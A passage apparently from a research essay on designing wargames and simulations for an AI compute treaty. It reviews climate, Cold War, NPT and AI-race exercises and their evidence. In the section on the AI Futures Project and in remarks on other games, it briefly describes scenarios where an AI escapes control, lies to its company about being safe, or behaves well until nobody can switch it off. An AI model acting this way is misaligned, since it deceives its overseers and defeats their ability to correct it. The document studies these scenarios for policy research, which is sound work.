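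A compute-treaty game could borrow these crisis rules almost unchanged. The MIRI draft has its own series of escalating steps, which starts with a complaint and can end in military strikes on data centres. If players risked prestige at each step, they would learn how hard it is for an accuser to drop a charge or for the accused to admit to it. The designer would have to make sure that accusing other players was not the best way to win.

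### Pledge, calculate, renegotiate

*World Climate* is a role-play of the United Nations climate talks in which a computer model calculates the results. More than 42,000 people in 77 countries took part between August 2015 and May 2018. Climate Interactive, which offers the exercise, recommends two to three hours and 8 to 50 participants, though the exercise can work with as many as 500.

The players form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. Each delegation gets a two-page memo about its emissions, its negotiating goals and public opinion at home. The facilitator, acting as a senior UN official, describes what will happen if emissions continue as usual and asks the delegations to keep warming by 2100 well below 2 °C. Each delegation then decides:

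- when its emissions will stop growing, when they will begin to fall, and by what percentage a year
- how much it will do to protect or plant forests
- how much it will pay into, or ask for from, the UN's Green Climate Fund

After the first negotiations, a speaker from each delegation announces its pledge. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a simplified climate model that calculates their effect on temperature, sea level and ocean acidity in about a second.

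According to Rooney-Varga and colleagues, the first pledges always fall short, and often lead to about 3.3 °C of warming. Players are surprised. In many sessions they have agreed that global emissions will peak and then decline slightly, and they can't see why the amount of carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising. The facilitator explains by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open:

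yearly change in atmospheric CO₂ = emissions − removals by land and oceans

Emissions are about twice removals. If removals are 50 units a year and emissions are 100, the level rises by 50 units a year. If emissions are cut to 90, it still rises by 40. The delegations then negotiate again with this in mind, and a third time if there is time. In the debrief, they discuss what happened and continue to use the model.

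### What a compute-treaty game could copy

The same sequence would suit a compute treaty, where the surprise could come from algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the delegations agree to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and promise to halve it every year. If efficiency triples every year, the effective compute available under the cap still grows by half each year and is almost eight times as large after five years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, effective compute is 243 times as large after five years. Players who thought they had agreed to slow AI down would want to know what had gone wrong, and a facilitator could show them that even at the lower rate, they would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year to keep effective compute from growing.

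There is no equivalent of C-ROADS for AI. C-ROADS closely matches both the climate record since 1850 and the projections of more detailed models, so a delegation that dislikes the result can't easily blame the facilitator. For AI, published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 3× to 60× a year, and there is no accepted way to estimate the chance of a disaster from effective compute. The two-state game uses a die roll with invented odds for that last step, so a player who lost that way could fairly object that the designer had decided the result.

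One solution is to build the disagreement into the game. C-ROADS already lets players change some assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. In a compute-treaty game, the facilitator could run the same agreement with efficiency growing 3×, 6× and 16× a year, and ask the delegations which rate they want to plan for. They would no longer have a single number to judge their success by, but real negotiators wouldn't have one either. A delegation that wanted a loose cap would also have a reason to argue for the lowest rate.

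A compute game would also need to show what states give up by limiting compute, since that loss tempts them to cheat. The Climate Action Simulation, a related exercise, partly does this for climate policy. Its model, En-ROADS, covers the energy system as well as the climate, so players see how their decisions affect both.

A more basic limitation of *World Climate* is that the facilitator enters each pledge as though the government will keep it, and no step lets a delegation cheat or withdraw. Players learn why modest promises are not enough, but they never experience breaking a treaty for good reasons. A compute-treaty game would need something like the secret allocation step in the two-state game, so that the model calculated the effect of what players did as well as what they promised.

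### How much players learn

Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed participants before and after 39 *World Climate* sessions in eight countries between 2015 and 2017. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% were new to the exercise and filled in enough of both surveys to be included. The table gives average scores on scales from 0 to 1. The effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. Researchers generally call 0.3 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

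| What the survey measured | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knowing its impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding how CO₂ accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The gains are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. For a designer of treaty games, the most encouraging gain is in understanding accumulation, which even well-educated adults find difficult and which the exercise teaches directly through failed pledges. People who might have resisted the message also gained. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets began with less knowledge and sense of urgency than those who favoured it, but afterwards the differences were no longer statistically significant.

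The study had no control group, however, so it can't show that *World Climate* works better than a good lecture, or how much of the change came from the game. Answering questions about climate change beforehand may have made people pay more attention to the subject. Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest follow-up studies to address them. Some of the researchers also ran sessions, and gains in hope were larger in those led by the core team.

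The lack of a control group matters most for the study's largest effects. Among the third of participants who started with the least sense of urgency, the effect size was 0.86, and the equivalent figure for intention to act was 0.85. Rooney-Varga and colleagues explain that people who already scored highly had little room to improve. That is surely part of the reason, but people with unusually low scores on one survey also tend to score closer to average on the next, whatever happens in between. High scores tend to fall for the same reason, and here they did fall slightly.

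The study's second survey recorded what people said between a few minutes and several days after playing, so it can't show whether they remembered the lesson a year later, and nobody checked whether they had acted on their intentions. The researchers did test whether volunteers had skewed the results. About 44% of participants had to attend as part of an unrelated course, and their gains were similar to those of people who had chosen to come.

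The researchers found that people who came to feel more urgency or hope also tended to report a stronger intention to act, but gains in knowledge had no significant link to intention. They take this as evidence that emotion moves people more than information does. If so, a treaty game could make players determined to act without teaching them anything true. This is a bigger problem when the game uses invented odds than when it uses a well-tested climate model.

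Published accounts of teaching games about AI mostly report things other than what players learned. Teaching is one of the aims of *Intelligence Rising*, the game from the Paris session. *Race to AGI* (Abecassis, 2024) describes a board game, also meant for teaching, that Abecassis designed for a course on AI governance. Players run American AI companies and compete for prestige and income. They can lose to foreign rivals, to a government takeover or to an AI that escapes control. Abecassis wanted people to feel the pressure that leaves such companies with little time or money for safety. The published summary mentions that the game won a prize for the best interactive project on the course, but reports no test of whether players learned anything.

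### Fun, accuracy and the players who leave

A player who gets bored and leaves learns very little, so designers have a reason to make even a serious game entertaining. Doing so can mean dropping part of what the game was meant to teach, as happened with *Balance of Power*. By early 1985, Crawford had a version that worked well as a simulation but was no fun to play. He had wanted to show how quarrels between small countries could drag the superpowers into nuclear war, but the small countries produced so much minor news that players couldn't tell what mattered. He reduced them to pawns, which made the game sharper but removed the danger he had set out to portray.

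Crawford also cut trade, because sanctions work slowly and lack drama. A designer who followed his example in a compute-treaty game would leave out export controls on chips, which are one of the main ways governments compete over AI. The designer might also be tempted to cut routine inspections, since most would find nothing.

*Project Basilisk* (2026), an online game about running an AI company, had the same problem. The player races to build artificial general intelligence and has to decide whether to cut safety work, overlook where data came from, or ignore warning signs that might scare investors. Its developer ranked the game's goals as meaning, education, balance and, last, fun. Nearly two thirds of the people who started the first version left in less than five minutes. After a day, under 1% had finished the game, which should take about 80 minutes.

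The developer looked at where people gave up and found that many had clicked around without understanding what to do. A tutorial helped. Most later players went through it, and those who did finished the game at four times the rate of those who didn't. Some of that difference is probably because patient players are more likely both to sit through a tutorial and to finish an 80-minute game. To measure the tutorial's effect, the developer would have had to give it to a random subset of players.

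The developer also considered softening the conflict between speed and safety so that players no longer had to make hard choices. That would probably have kept more people playing, but it would have removed the lesson. The tutorial was a better compromise because it made the game easier to understand without changing what it taught. But finishing rates and star ratings measure whether people like a game, and the developer admitted that its educational value was harder to measure.

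*World Climate* avoids much of this problem. Its players are in a room together, often in a class they have to attend, and spend most of the session talking to one another. Players tolerate abstract rules more easily when a friend across the table is refusing to cut emissions. This favours teaching about a compute treaty through a facilitated session rather than a solo game on a website, although a session will reach fewer people.

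Crawford argues on Erasmatazz that a game about world politics needs to get processes right more than data. It can misstate Ghana's national income as long as it correctly shows how national incomes change. Similarly, the designer of a compute-treaty game can round off the speed of an H100, but leaving out a process such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency would teach players that a fixed compute cap stops AI progress.

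How accurate a game must be depends on who is playing. Crawford compares a home flight simulator, which only has to feel right, with one for training pilots, who could repeat in the air a mistake they learned on the ground. A student can play the two-state game with a breakout time of 29 days and learn why early warning matters. An official who used that figure in real negotiations could agree to an inspection schedule far too slow, or give up a lot for one faster than necessary.

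## The case for exploration: arms-control and technology exercises before AI

The facilitator of a *World Climate* session knows before it starts that the first pledges will fall short. Other organisers run games to find out what a government might do in a crisis, and they hope that players will think of moves the organisers missed.

The argument for using games this way is that analysts can't compare options they haven't thought of. Asking a committee helps less than it should, because its members often share the same assumptions. In a game, some of them have to play the rival and look for whatever the planners have overlooked. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, argued that players benefit from facing a hostile opponent who starts from very different assumptions. He thought that neither thinking alone nor friendly discussion provides this.

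The two-state game leaves little room for surprises of this kind. When North's inspectors found the hidden cluster, North could only demand the chips or leave the treaty. A player free to write any order might have tried to steal South's new model, offered South's engineers asylum, or proposed that both states control the model jointly. A designer who had not thought of these moves would learn from seeing a player try one.

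### Political gaming at RAND

Modern political games owe much to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In the mid-1950s, its mathematicians and social scientists built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these games, the mathematicians failed because they could not turn human behaviour into useful and accurate numbers for their payoff tables. The social scientists did better, and universities and the State Department adopted their model. Bloomfield reports that RAND's gamers tried to score political and economic factors but soon gave up because they decided that scores would oversimplify the world and confuse their judgement of each strategy.

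In RAND's games, teams played governments and submitted their moves in writing. Umpires ruled on whether each move was plausible before it took effect. A separate "nature" team invented events outside the players' control, such as a crisis in another part of the world, and added complications when play slowed down.

Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, claimed three benefits for the procedure, which their division had spent five years developing. It educated the players, let them test a strategy before anyone used it in the real world, and pointed to problems that needed more research.

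The second claim is the most ambitious. Bloomfield mentions some startling successes, including a 1956 RAND game in which the Soviet Union withdrew small contingents from Germany and NATO members fell out over using force against Nasser's Egypt. Newspapers soon reported both as real events. But he remained unsure that games could predict anything, because he thought people were too perverse and Americans playing foreigners might not react as the foreigners would. Correct guesses are also weak evidence without a record of the wrong ones.

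His best example is more about imagination than prediction. In a 1958 game, MIT students foresaw that French settlers and soldiers in Algeria would rebel, as they soon did. The umpires had questioned whether the move was plausible. If they had overruled the students, the game would have included only events the umpires already considered plausible.

### A revolt, two teams and a control group

Bloomfield held his first exercise for senior scholars and officials in 1958 at Endicott House in Dedham, Massachusetts. Ten teams dealt with a coup in Poland. He concluded that even a crisis on the front line of the Cold War need not lead to fighting if the teams act as their governments probably would.

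Bloomfield (1961), in *The Political Exercise*, describes the second exercise, held at the same house in September 1960. Its players were mostly well-known diplomats and scholars. Seven of them played the United States and seven the Soviet Union, with a military adviser on each team. In the scenario, rebels were fighting the corrupt, pro-Western government of a poor country. The rebel leader had earlier asked the American ambassador for support and got none. The Soviet Union now backed the rebels, and the government was asking the United States for help. Each team had to decide how far to support its side and whether to send troops.

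Bloomfield told the Soviet team to behave as the real Soviet leaders probably would. The American team could try strategies that the government of the day would have rejected. Play then went as follows:

1. Each team wrote down its view of the situation, its aims and the developments it foresaw, and then its first moves.
2. A Control Group of two umpires and five consultants checked whether the moves were plausible. It made up the reactions of the rest of the world and described the new situation to both teams.
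3. The teams responded with new moves. They went through four rounds in three days.
4. On the fourth morning, everyone met for a three-hour "post-mortem", which served as the debrief.

The teams had no direct contact. Every message passed through the umpires, who could also "leak" secrets when that seemed realistic.

Bloomfield was especially pleased with the military advisers. If fighting broke out, the two teams' advisers and a third from the Control Group could quickly estimate how it would go, so the politicians could keep negotiating instead of ending the game at the first shot. A compute-treaty exercise could use engineers in the same way. If one team left the treaty, engineers from both sides could agree on its breakout time so the facilitator wouldn't have to guess.

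The misunderstandings between the teams were among the results that most intrigued Bloomfield. One player wrote afterwards that the game had shown how long a team can follow a strategy that its enemy does not understand. A single analyst would struggle to produce this effect, because someone who writes both sides' plans knows what each side means. In the post-mortem, the teams discovered the misunderstandings by comparing what they had intended with what their opponents had seen. However, the ban on direct contact probably caused some of the confusion, since real governments can send an ambassador to ask what the other side means.

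The escalation at the end is harder to learn from, because the umpires engineered it. They wanted to study decisions about military force, but both teams kept avoiding a confrontation. Between the third and fourth rounds, the umpires moved the clock forward 30 days and told each side that its position had worsened unacceptably. Both teams then had to consider sending troops, and the game ended in hostilities. One umpire said afterwards that the crisis would have come eventually anyway. That is possible, but the players had shown no sign of wanting a crisis in the first three rounds.

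Bloomfield saw promise in using such exercises to test ideas that researchers had reached by other means, to produce new ideas and, more controversially, to add to the list of things that might happen in a conflict. He did not claim to have forecast the fate of the country in the scenario, since the game had followed only one of many possible paths. He also thought it too early for a general theory of political gaming. In the same decade, the economist Thomas Schelling and RAND's Robert Levine argued over whether games prove anything.

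He did propose a good test, in which another institution would replay the same crisis while a group of planners discussed it around a table without playing. Comparing the results would show whether the game had revealed anything a meeting would have missed. In his 1959 paper he had suggested a third comparison, with "one mad genius in a closet".

### What MIT's players thought they had gained

By early 1965, MIT had run nine exercises. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) reports the views of 82 of the 148 people who had taken part. These players rated how valuable gaming was for various possible uses, compared with other methods they knew, from 0 (valueless) to 6 (uniquely valuable).

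| Use of gaming | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Finding policy options that nobody had anticipated | 4.2 |
| Finding unanticipated outcomes when strategies conflict | 4.1 |
| Producing new hypotheses about how leaders handle crises | 4.0 |
| Testing such hypotheses | 3.8 |
| Working out the likely effects of American policies in a crisis | 3.7 |
| Working out how others would probably react to American moves | 3.4 |

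The order of the ratings supports the case for exploration, since players thought games were better at suggesting possibilities than at judging which were likely. But the differences are small, and the ratings are opinions from people who had agreed to spend several days playing and were answering a survey by the institution that had invited them.

About 70% said they had learned something. Barringer and Whaley concluded that the games had mostly made players more aware of things they already knew. This is a smaller benefit than discovering a new move, but it can still help a planner who has stopped questioning an assumption.

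The survey also included 14 multiple-choice questions about crises from the earlier games. People who had played a crisis gave much the same answers as people who had not. Barringer and Whaley took this as evidence that playing does not narrow people's thinking about similar crises later. The answers give no clear sign that playing broadened it either, but the questions offered only options that the games had already considered, so respondents could not suggest new ones.

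A fifth of the respondents complained that it was difficult to imagine a world several years ahead in which a few important things had changed and everything else had stayed the same. Players who had this difficulty tended to fall back on what they knew about the present. This matters particularly for games about AI. In a compute-treaty exercise set in 2030, players would have to accept new chips, better algorithms and perhaps a new kind of military threat all at once, and they might instead play out today's politics with larger numbers.

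### Imaginary nations with programmed rules

Nobody could repeat one of MIT's exercises exactly, so it was impossible to tell how much the result depended on the crisis and how much on the participants. Harold Guetzkow of Northwestern University needed a more controlled game to test theories about international relations. In his Inter-Nation Simulation, people play the decision-makers of imaginary countries within programmed rules. Each country has a stock of resources and capabilities, and its players choose from a fairly standard set of moves to achieve as many of their goals as they can.

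Guetzkow used imaginary countries because someone who plays the Soviet Union may act out a personal idea of how Russians behave, whereas someone who plays an invented country has little to go on except its position. Researchers can then use the results to learn about the structure of the system. Bloomfield thought imaginary countries were a clear disadvantage for anyone who wanted to prepare players for the real world.

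*Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology* (Brody, 1963) used simulation to study what would happen to the international system as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Only four countries had tested one by 1963, so there was no historical example to study. Fixed rules suit this kind of question because researchers can start several simulated worlds from the same numbers, give the weapon to more states in some of them, and compare how well the alliances hold together.

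The method would work for compute treaties too. Researchers could test whether a cap agreed by two states survives when five others gain enough chips to break it. They would first have to write rules for what a state gains from breaking the cap and how much an ally's promise of protection is worth. If they set the value of that promise too low, alliances could collapse for reasons unrelated to the spread of chips.

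Programmed rules also limit what players can discover. Shubik and Brewer (1971) note in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* that critics dismissed free-form games as unscientific because nobody could replicate them, but that rigid games usually stopped players from pursuing any interesting possibility the designer had left out. Their compromise used one player, a computer and partly flexible rules. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, fully automated the Inter-Nation Simulation, replacing all its human players. This made the simulation easy to run repeatedly but left no players to try something the programmer hadn't anticipated.

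### Rehearsing a treaty conference at Monterey

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Its members promise to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, work towards disarmament and cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy, and meet regularly to review progress. William Potter created a course at what is now the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, California, in which students spend a whole semester simulating one of these meetings.

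In Middlebury's simulation, according to the course description, students represent ten or more states, usually in delegations of two, and start from the real-world situation. They have to settle on positions and find common ground on issues such as safeguards (inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use), nuclear terrorism and the rules for leaving the treaty. Stanford has run a similar simulation with 18 delegations, according to CISAC, its centre for international security.

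Students at Monterey often rehearse talks before they take place. In autumn 2013, they simulated a preparatory meeting planned for 2014. The Middlebury Institute's *Senior Diplomats Participate in NPT Negotiation Simulation Class* (2013) reports that two ambassadors played themselves. This partly solves Bloomfield's problem of Americans guessing how foreigners think, because an ambassador can immediately tell a student that a government would never accept a proposal. But an ambassador may find it harder than a student to abandon an official position, and so be less likely to try something new.

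Potter describes his simulations as "active learning", and the course exists to train negotiators, so it does not need to produce a proposal that real governments could sign. It can still help with exploration, because students who get stuck over a clause in the autumn have found a problem that diplomats may face in the spring. Some of the students may even attend the real talks. The Middlebury Institute's *Students Participate in UN Negotiations as Members of National Delegations* recounts that dozens of the institute's staff, students and former students took part in the 2014 meeting in New York.

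### A pandemic exercise for senior leaders

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, has run much shorter exercises with more senior players. On 17 March 2021, NTI and the Munich Security Conference held their third exercise on biological threats. The 19 participants, who joined by video, were leaders and experts from Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe, with backgrounds including public health, the biotechnology industry and international security. They worked through a fictional global pandemic and considered where national and international defences fell short and how to improve them.

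*Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) reports the exercise's findings and recommends, among other things, strengthening the international systems for assessing pandemic risks, issuing warnings and investigating where outbreaks came from. NTI wrote the recommendations after the exercise and says that the participants do not necessarily agree with them, so they are the organiser's proposals rather than an agreement among the 19 leaders who took part.

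NTI also says that it designed the exercise to draw senior leaders' attention to the urgent need for better pandemic defences. The organisers held this main conclusion before anyone played, so the exercise can't count as independent evidence for it, although few people would have disputed it in the second year of COVID-19. NTI writes that the exercise and other studies together make a compelling case for much stronger disease surveillance worldwide, but most of the support has to come from the other studies. NTI could have shown what the exercise contributed by writing down its recommendations beforehand and marking the ones that the discussion changed.

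### Countable weapons and a settled text

An exercise about AI can borrow a good deal from these older ones, because the players supply the bargaining, misunderstandings and quarrels between allies, whatever the weapon. But the organiser has to include enough countries. Bloomfield admitted that he had gone too far in reducing the revolt to a contest between two superpowers, and that his players needed to know much more about everyone else. A compute exercise with only American and Chinese teams would repeat his mistake, because neither superpower could control the supply of chips without Taiwan and the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

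Arms-control players also start with established facts. In Harvard's *Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* (2019), a simulation for students, each country has its real number of missiles and warheads, and past agreements have their real terms. If one delegation offers to cut its warheads by a third, the others know roughly what that means. Checking the cut is difficult enough that researchers have held field exercises in warhead inspection. But a limit of 1,000 warheads keeps the same meaning over time, unlike a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which allows a more capable AI system every year.

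NPT simulations also have a settled text. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and it lets any member leave on three months' notice. Students can argue over whether that notice period makes leaving too easy because they are all reading the same clause. Players in a compute exercise would first have to choose a draft, and even the two versions of the MIRI treaty differ on who can order an inspection.

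*Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation* (Erath, 2026) describes an exercise that avoided this problem by supplying a fictional treaty. On 27 April 2026, five teams of students, representing the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, met to finish negotiating limits on AI in nuclear command and control. Such a treaty covers which decisions militaries may leave to machines, so delegates can negotiate it without knowing how many chips each country has. The organiser of a compute exercise would have to invent both the treaty and the chip totals, and any team that disliked the result could dispute either.

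## The case for exploration: exercises on the race to advanced AI

Most exercises about AI begin with the players in a race and no treaty, so any limits have to come from bargains they strike during play. The organiser doesn't have to supply a treaty text, and the players can show whether rivals under pressure would want an agreement and what they would give up for one.

### How *Intelligence Rising* works

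Work on *Intelligence Rising*, the game from the Paris session, started in 2018. Until mid-2019 it was free play, in which players took on roles and improvised. Late that summer its developers met for five days at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, and produced the first fully structured version. They held another workshop in February 2020.

Players form teams, typically four, that represent governments and technology firms, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). A team might play the United States, China, Google or Baidu. Each team spends some of its resources on advancing along the technology tree. Teams can act openly or tell only the facilitator what they are doing. Dice settle actions that might fail, and the facilitator works out how the results affect everyone else.

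Suppose the Chinese team secretly orders its spies to steal an American firm's best model, and the theft succeeds on a dice roll. The American teams may not find out. If they don't, they will misjudge how far ahead they are in the next negotiation, and may refuse a deal they would have accepted had they known. In the two-state game, a player's only secrets were the hidden chips and what they were used for.

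Making firms separate teams also makes it harder for a state to keep its promises. In the two-state game, North's player controlled every chip in the country, so North could keep any promise it wanted to. In *Intelligence Rising*, a president who wants to slow down has to persuade or compel a company whose player wants to win.

### What three facilitators saw in 43 games

The developers reviewed 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Their evidence comes from an interview in which three facilitators answered set questions about what they had observed. Nobody went through a record of each game to count what the players did.

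The firms usually ended up racing each other. Axios reports that they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players tried to acquire everything that drives AI progress, including researchers, computing power and data, and they tended to form rival blocs. Model theft and conflict over Taiwan came up repeatedly. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", the developers' term for systems powerful enough to remake society.

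Players found it hard to reach agreements, and those they did reach often involved deception. This finding and the one about firms are the most relevant to a compute treaty. If a company misleads its own government about safety, that government could sign a cap in good faith and break it unknowingly. Inspectors would therefore have to check companies' records as well as governments' declarations. A government might welcome foreign inspectors because they would tell it what its own companies were doing.

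The facilitators also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the world less stable. This suggests that restricting the chip supply is a risky way to limit AI. A team cut off from new chips still has its old ones, and it now has a grievance and perhaps a reason to hurry. Unlike an export ban, the MIRI draft would cover existing chips, by moving them into declared sites, and would apply to every member alike.

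American firms and American leaders often clashed over autonomous weapons, but they settled these disputes by trading policies or resources. A game with one player per country would not have shown this bargaining. These trades also suggest how a government might get a firm to accept a compute cap, for instance by offering contracts or access to data.

These findings depend on memory, and words such as "often" and "sometimes" are imprecise. A breach in 15 games and a breach in 35 could both count as often. People also remember an invasion of Taiwan better than a dull agreement that held. And the three facilitators were recalling outcomes they had partly decided themselves. In Paris, for example, Gruetzemacher told the players that their export ban had made an invasion more likely.

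According to Axios, the developers say they have grown more worried about military action over the years. Watching players may have contributed to this. But between 2020 and 2024, the United States also restricted chip exports to China, and ChatGPT led heads of government to take up AI. The developers would probably have become more worried even without running the games.

*Intelligence Rising* could produce better evidence with little extra effort. Because secret orders pass through the facilitator, the organisers know who cheated and when, which real diplomats rarely know. The organisers could log every offer, promise and secret order. They could then ask two people who had not run the game to record independently which agreements the players made, who broke them and how long the others took to notice. Even so, 43 games would give only a rough estimate of how often players cheat. If players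 reached an agreement in 20 games and broke it in 10 of those, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

The facilitators' memories are more useful for exploration than this suggests, because a planner listing ways an agreement could fail doesn't need to know how common each one is. One game in which a firm deceived its own government is enough to put that possibility on the list. The developers also noticed that problems such as misinformation and bias appear long before very powerful AI, and that the technology can develop along widely different paths. Both observations are good reasons not to plan for a single scenario.

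### Someone has to play the AI

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs a looser tabletop exercise that takes about half a day. Participants play governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves, and the facilitator uses judgement to decide most outcomes.

Having a person play the AI lets an exercise explore deception and trust. In the two-state game, a die decides whether a system escapes control, so the players can only work out the odds. A human player can lie when a company asks whether the AI is safe to deploy, offer one government help against another, or behave well until nobody can switch the AI off. The other players then have to decide how much to trust a clever adviser whose aims they can't see.

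Having a person play an AI has a weakness that Bloomfield noticed when Americans played Soviet leaders, but in a more extreme form. He could at least compare his players with real Soviet leaders, whereas nobody knows what goals a superintelligent system would have. A human player also can't think of plans that are beyond human ability, so the role is most credible for systems roughly as capable as people. Results can also differ sharply between sessions, and two of the group's ended in opposite ways.

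*AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive, draws on wargames, trend extrapolations and comments from experts. Rodriguez and Cox summarize its two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Using games this way makes sense because players can suggest moves that writers would not have thought of. But the writers choose which moves to keep, and readers can't easily tell which events came from the players and which from the writers.

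### A slowdown worked out on paper

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario with a better ending. It is "a recommendation, not a prediction", although the group considers it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A calls for a deal among all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly. Larsen, who spoke to Axios about the plan, wanted development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year, which would give governments time to deal with safety, job losses and concentrated power. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, calls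 a joint regulatory regime for AI the linchpin of the plan.

This treaty is much softer than the MIRI draft. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Countries spend the intervening decade learning to make AI safe, spreading its benefits and keeping their decisions reversible. The economy still grows extremely fast. A government that would never sign a halt might sign this treaty, because the government would still get most of the rewards.

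Writing out a slowdown year by year can test whether it would work, because an author who says that inspectors visit data centres in a certain year has to explain who trained them, what they measure and why the host let them in. A short policy paper can recommend "verification" without answering these questions or finding out whether it would work. The group says that the point of the project was to work through such details step by step instead of relying on abstractions.

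Ten years is a long time for any limit on compute, however, because algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run after a decade can match one that used about 59,000 times as much compute at the start. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the figure is 60 million. Progress would probably slow under a treaty, but a slowdown that lasted until 2040 would have to restrain research on better methods as well as the use of chips. One criticism of Plan A is that it largely discounts the chance that a small laboratory could discover a way to build superintelligence without vast amounts of compute. Inspections of large data centres would miss such a laboratory.

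Some readers also think the plan assumes that the treaty will eventually break down. On that reading, the slowdown is worth having only if safety research advances faster than capability in the meantime. The two-state game shows how a treaty could fail by this standard while still in force. Between the first year and the third, North's safety score rose by 0.8 but the capability of a legal run rose by 1.0, so North had a smaller margin of safety after two years of restraint than it had at the start.

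The larger problem is that the same people wrote both governments' moves. China accepts inspections in the story because they decided it would. They may have good reasons for thinking so, but they could not misunderstand their own offer, as Bloomfield's two teams misunderstood each other. The group could use its existing exercise to test Plan A. It could give the American team the plan as an opening proposal, tell the Chinese team to pursue China's interests as the players see them, and see which clauses that team rejects. Chinese participants would make the test more convincing.

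### Advising one president

RAND, the home of the Cold War games, has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI." Participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. They have to recommend how the president should respond to an AI crisis that has just begun. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page reports hundreds of such simulations.

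Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain the method. A session takes two hours, needs no preparation and has ten to 16 participants. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Participants speak for the department they have been given, without having to imitate the person who runs it. The session has two turns:

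1. An expert briefs the committee on the crisis. The committee asks questions, then discusses its aims and the courses of action that its fictional staff has prepared.
2. The crisis develops, usually for the worse. The committee hears a new briefing and advises again, then looks back at its earlier advice.

Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then search the notes from several sessions for the judgements the advice depended on, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the plans somebody should have written beforehand.

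The series starts from the view that the government probably can't deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because nobody knows what form the problem will take. RAND expects policy to develop through crises and wants officials to be ready for them. This is a reasonable way to prepare for a cyberattack, but it is less suited to a compute treaty, which states would have to sign before the dangerous training run. In some sessions, though, participants also "backcast", or work out what someone could have done earlier to prevent the crisis. An organiser interested in treaties could spend the second hour on that and ask what agreement, signed two years before, would have prevented it.

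Each scenario takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that technology and politics have barely changed apart from one development. This avoids the difficulty some of MIT's players had in imagining a world several years ahead. It also excludes slow problems, such as a compute cap that becomes less effective over five years as algorithms improve.

No participant plays China. The actions of the rest of the world are scripted, and the second turn goes ahead whatever the committee recommended in the first. Girven, a RAND researcher who has written about the series, says that it gives "structured feedback" to a field that is still largely speculative. Since the participants' advice does not change events, that feedback comes from their discussion. A session like this closely resembles the round-table discussion that Bloomfield wanted to test his own games against.

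### *Two Moonshots*: race or reach an understanding

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six sessions of the scenario closest to a compute treaty. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

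Participants had trouble deciding what to believe because the Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement both rested on technical claims that the committee couldn't check. Participants also disagreed about what was holding American companies back. Many recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a chance to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

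The main dispute was about what would happen if China built AGI first. Participants who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures to save time. Those who worried more about losing to China than about dangers to humanity wanted to hinder China or speed up American work, while those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American lead to reach an entente, or understanding, with China.

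In terms of the two payoff tables, the committee members were arguing about how much a state gains by racing against a rival that holds back. Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice followed from their view on this, which suggests that an official's opinion of a treaty depends heavily on a technical forecast. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a lead in AGI would last, an ability that would be as useful to treaty negotiators as to generals.

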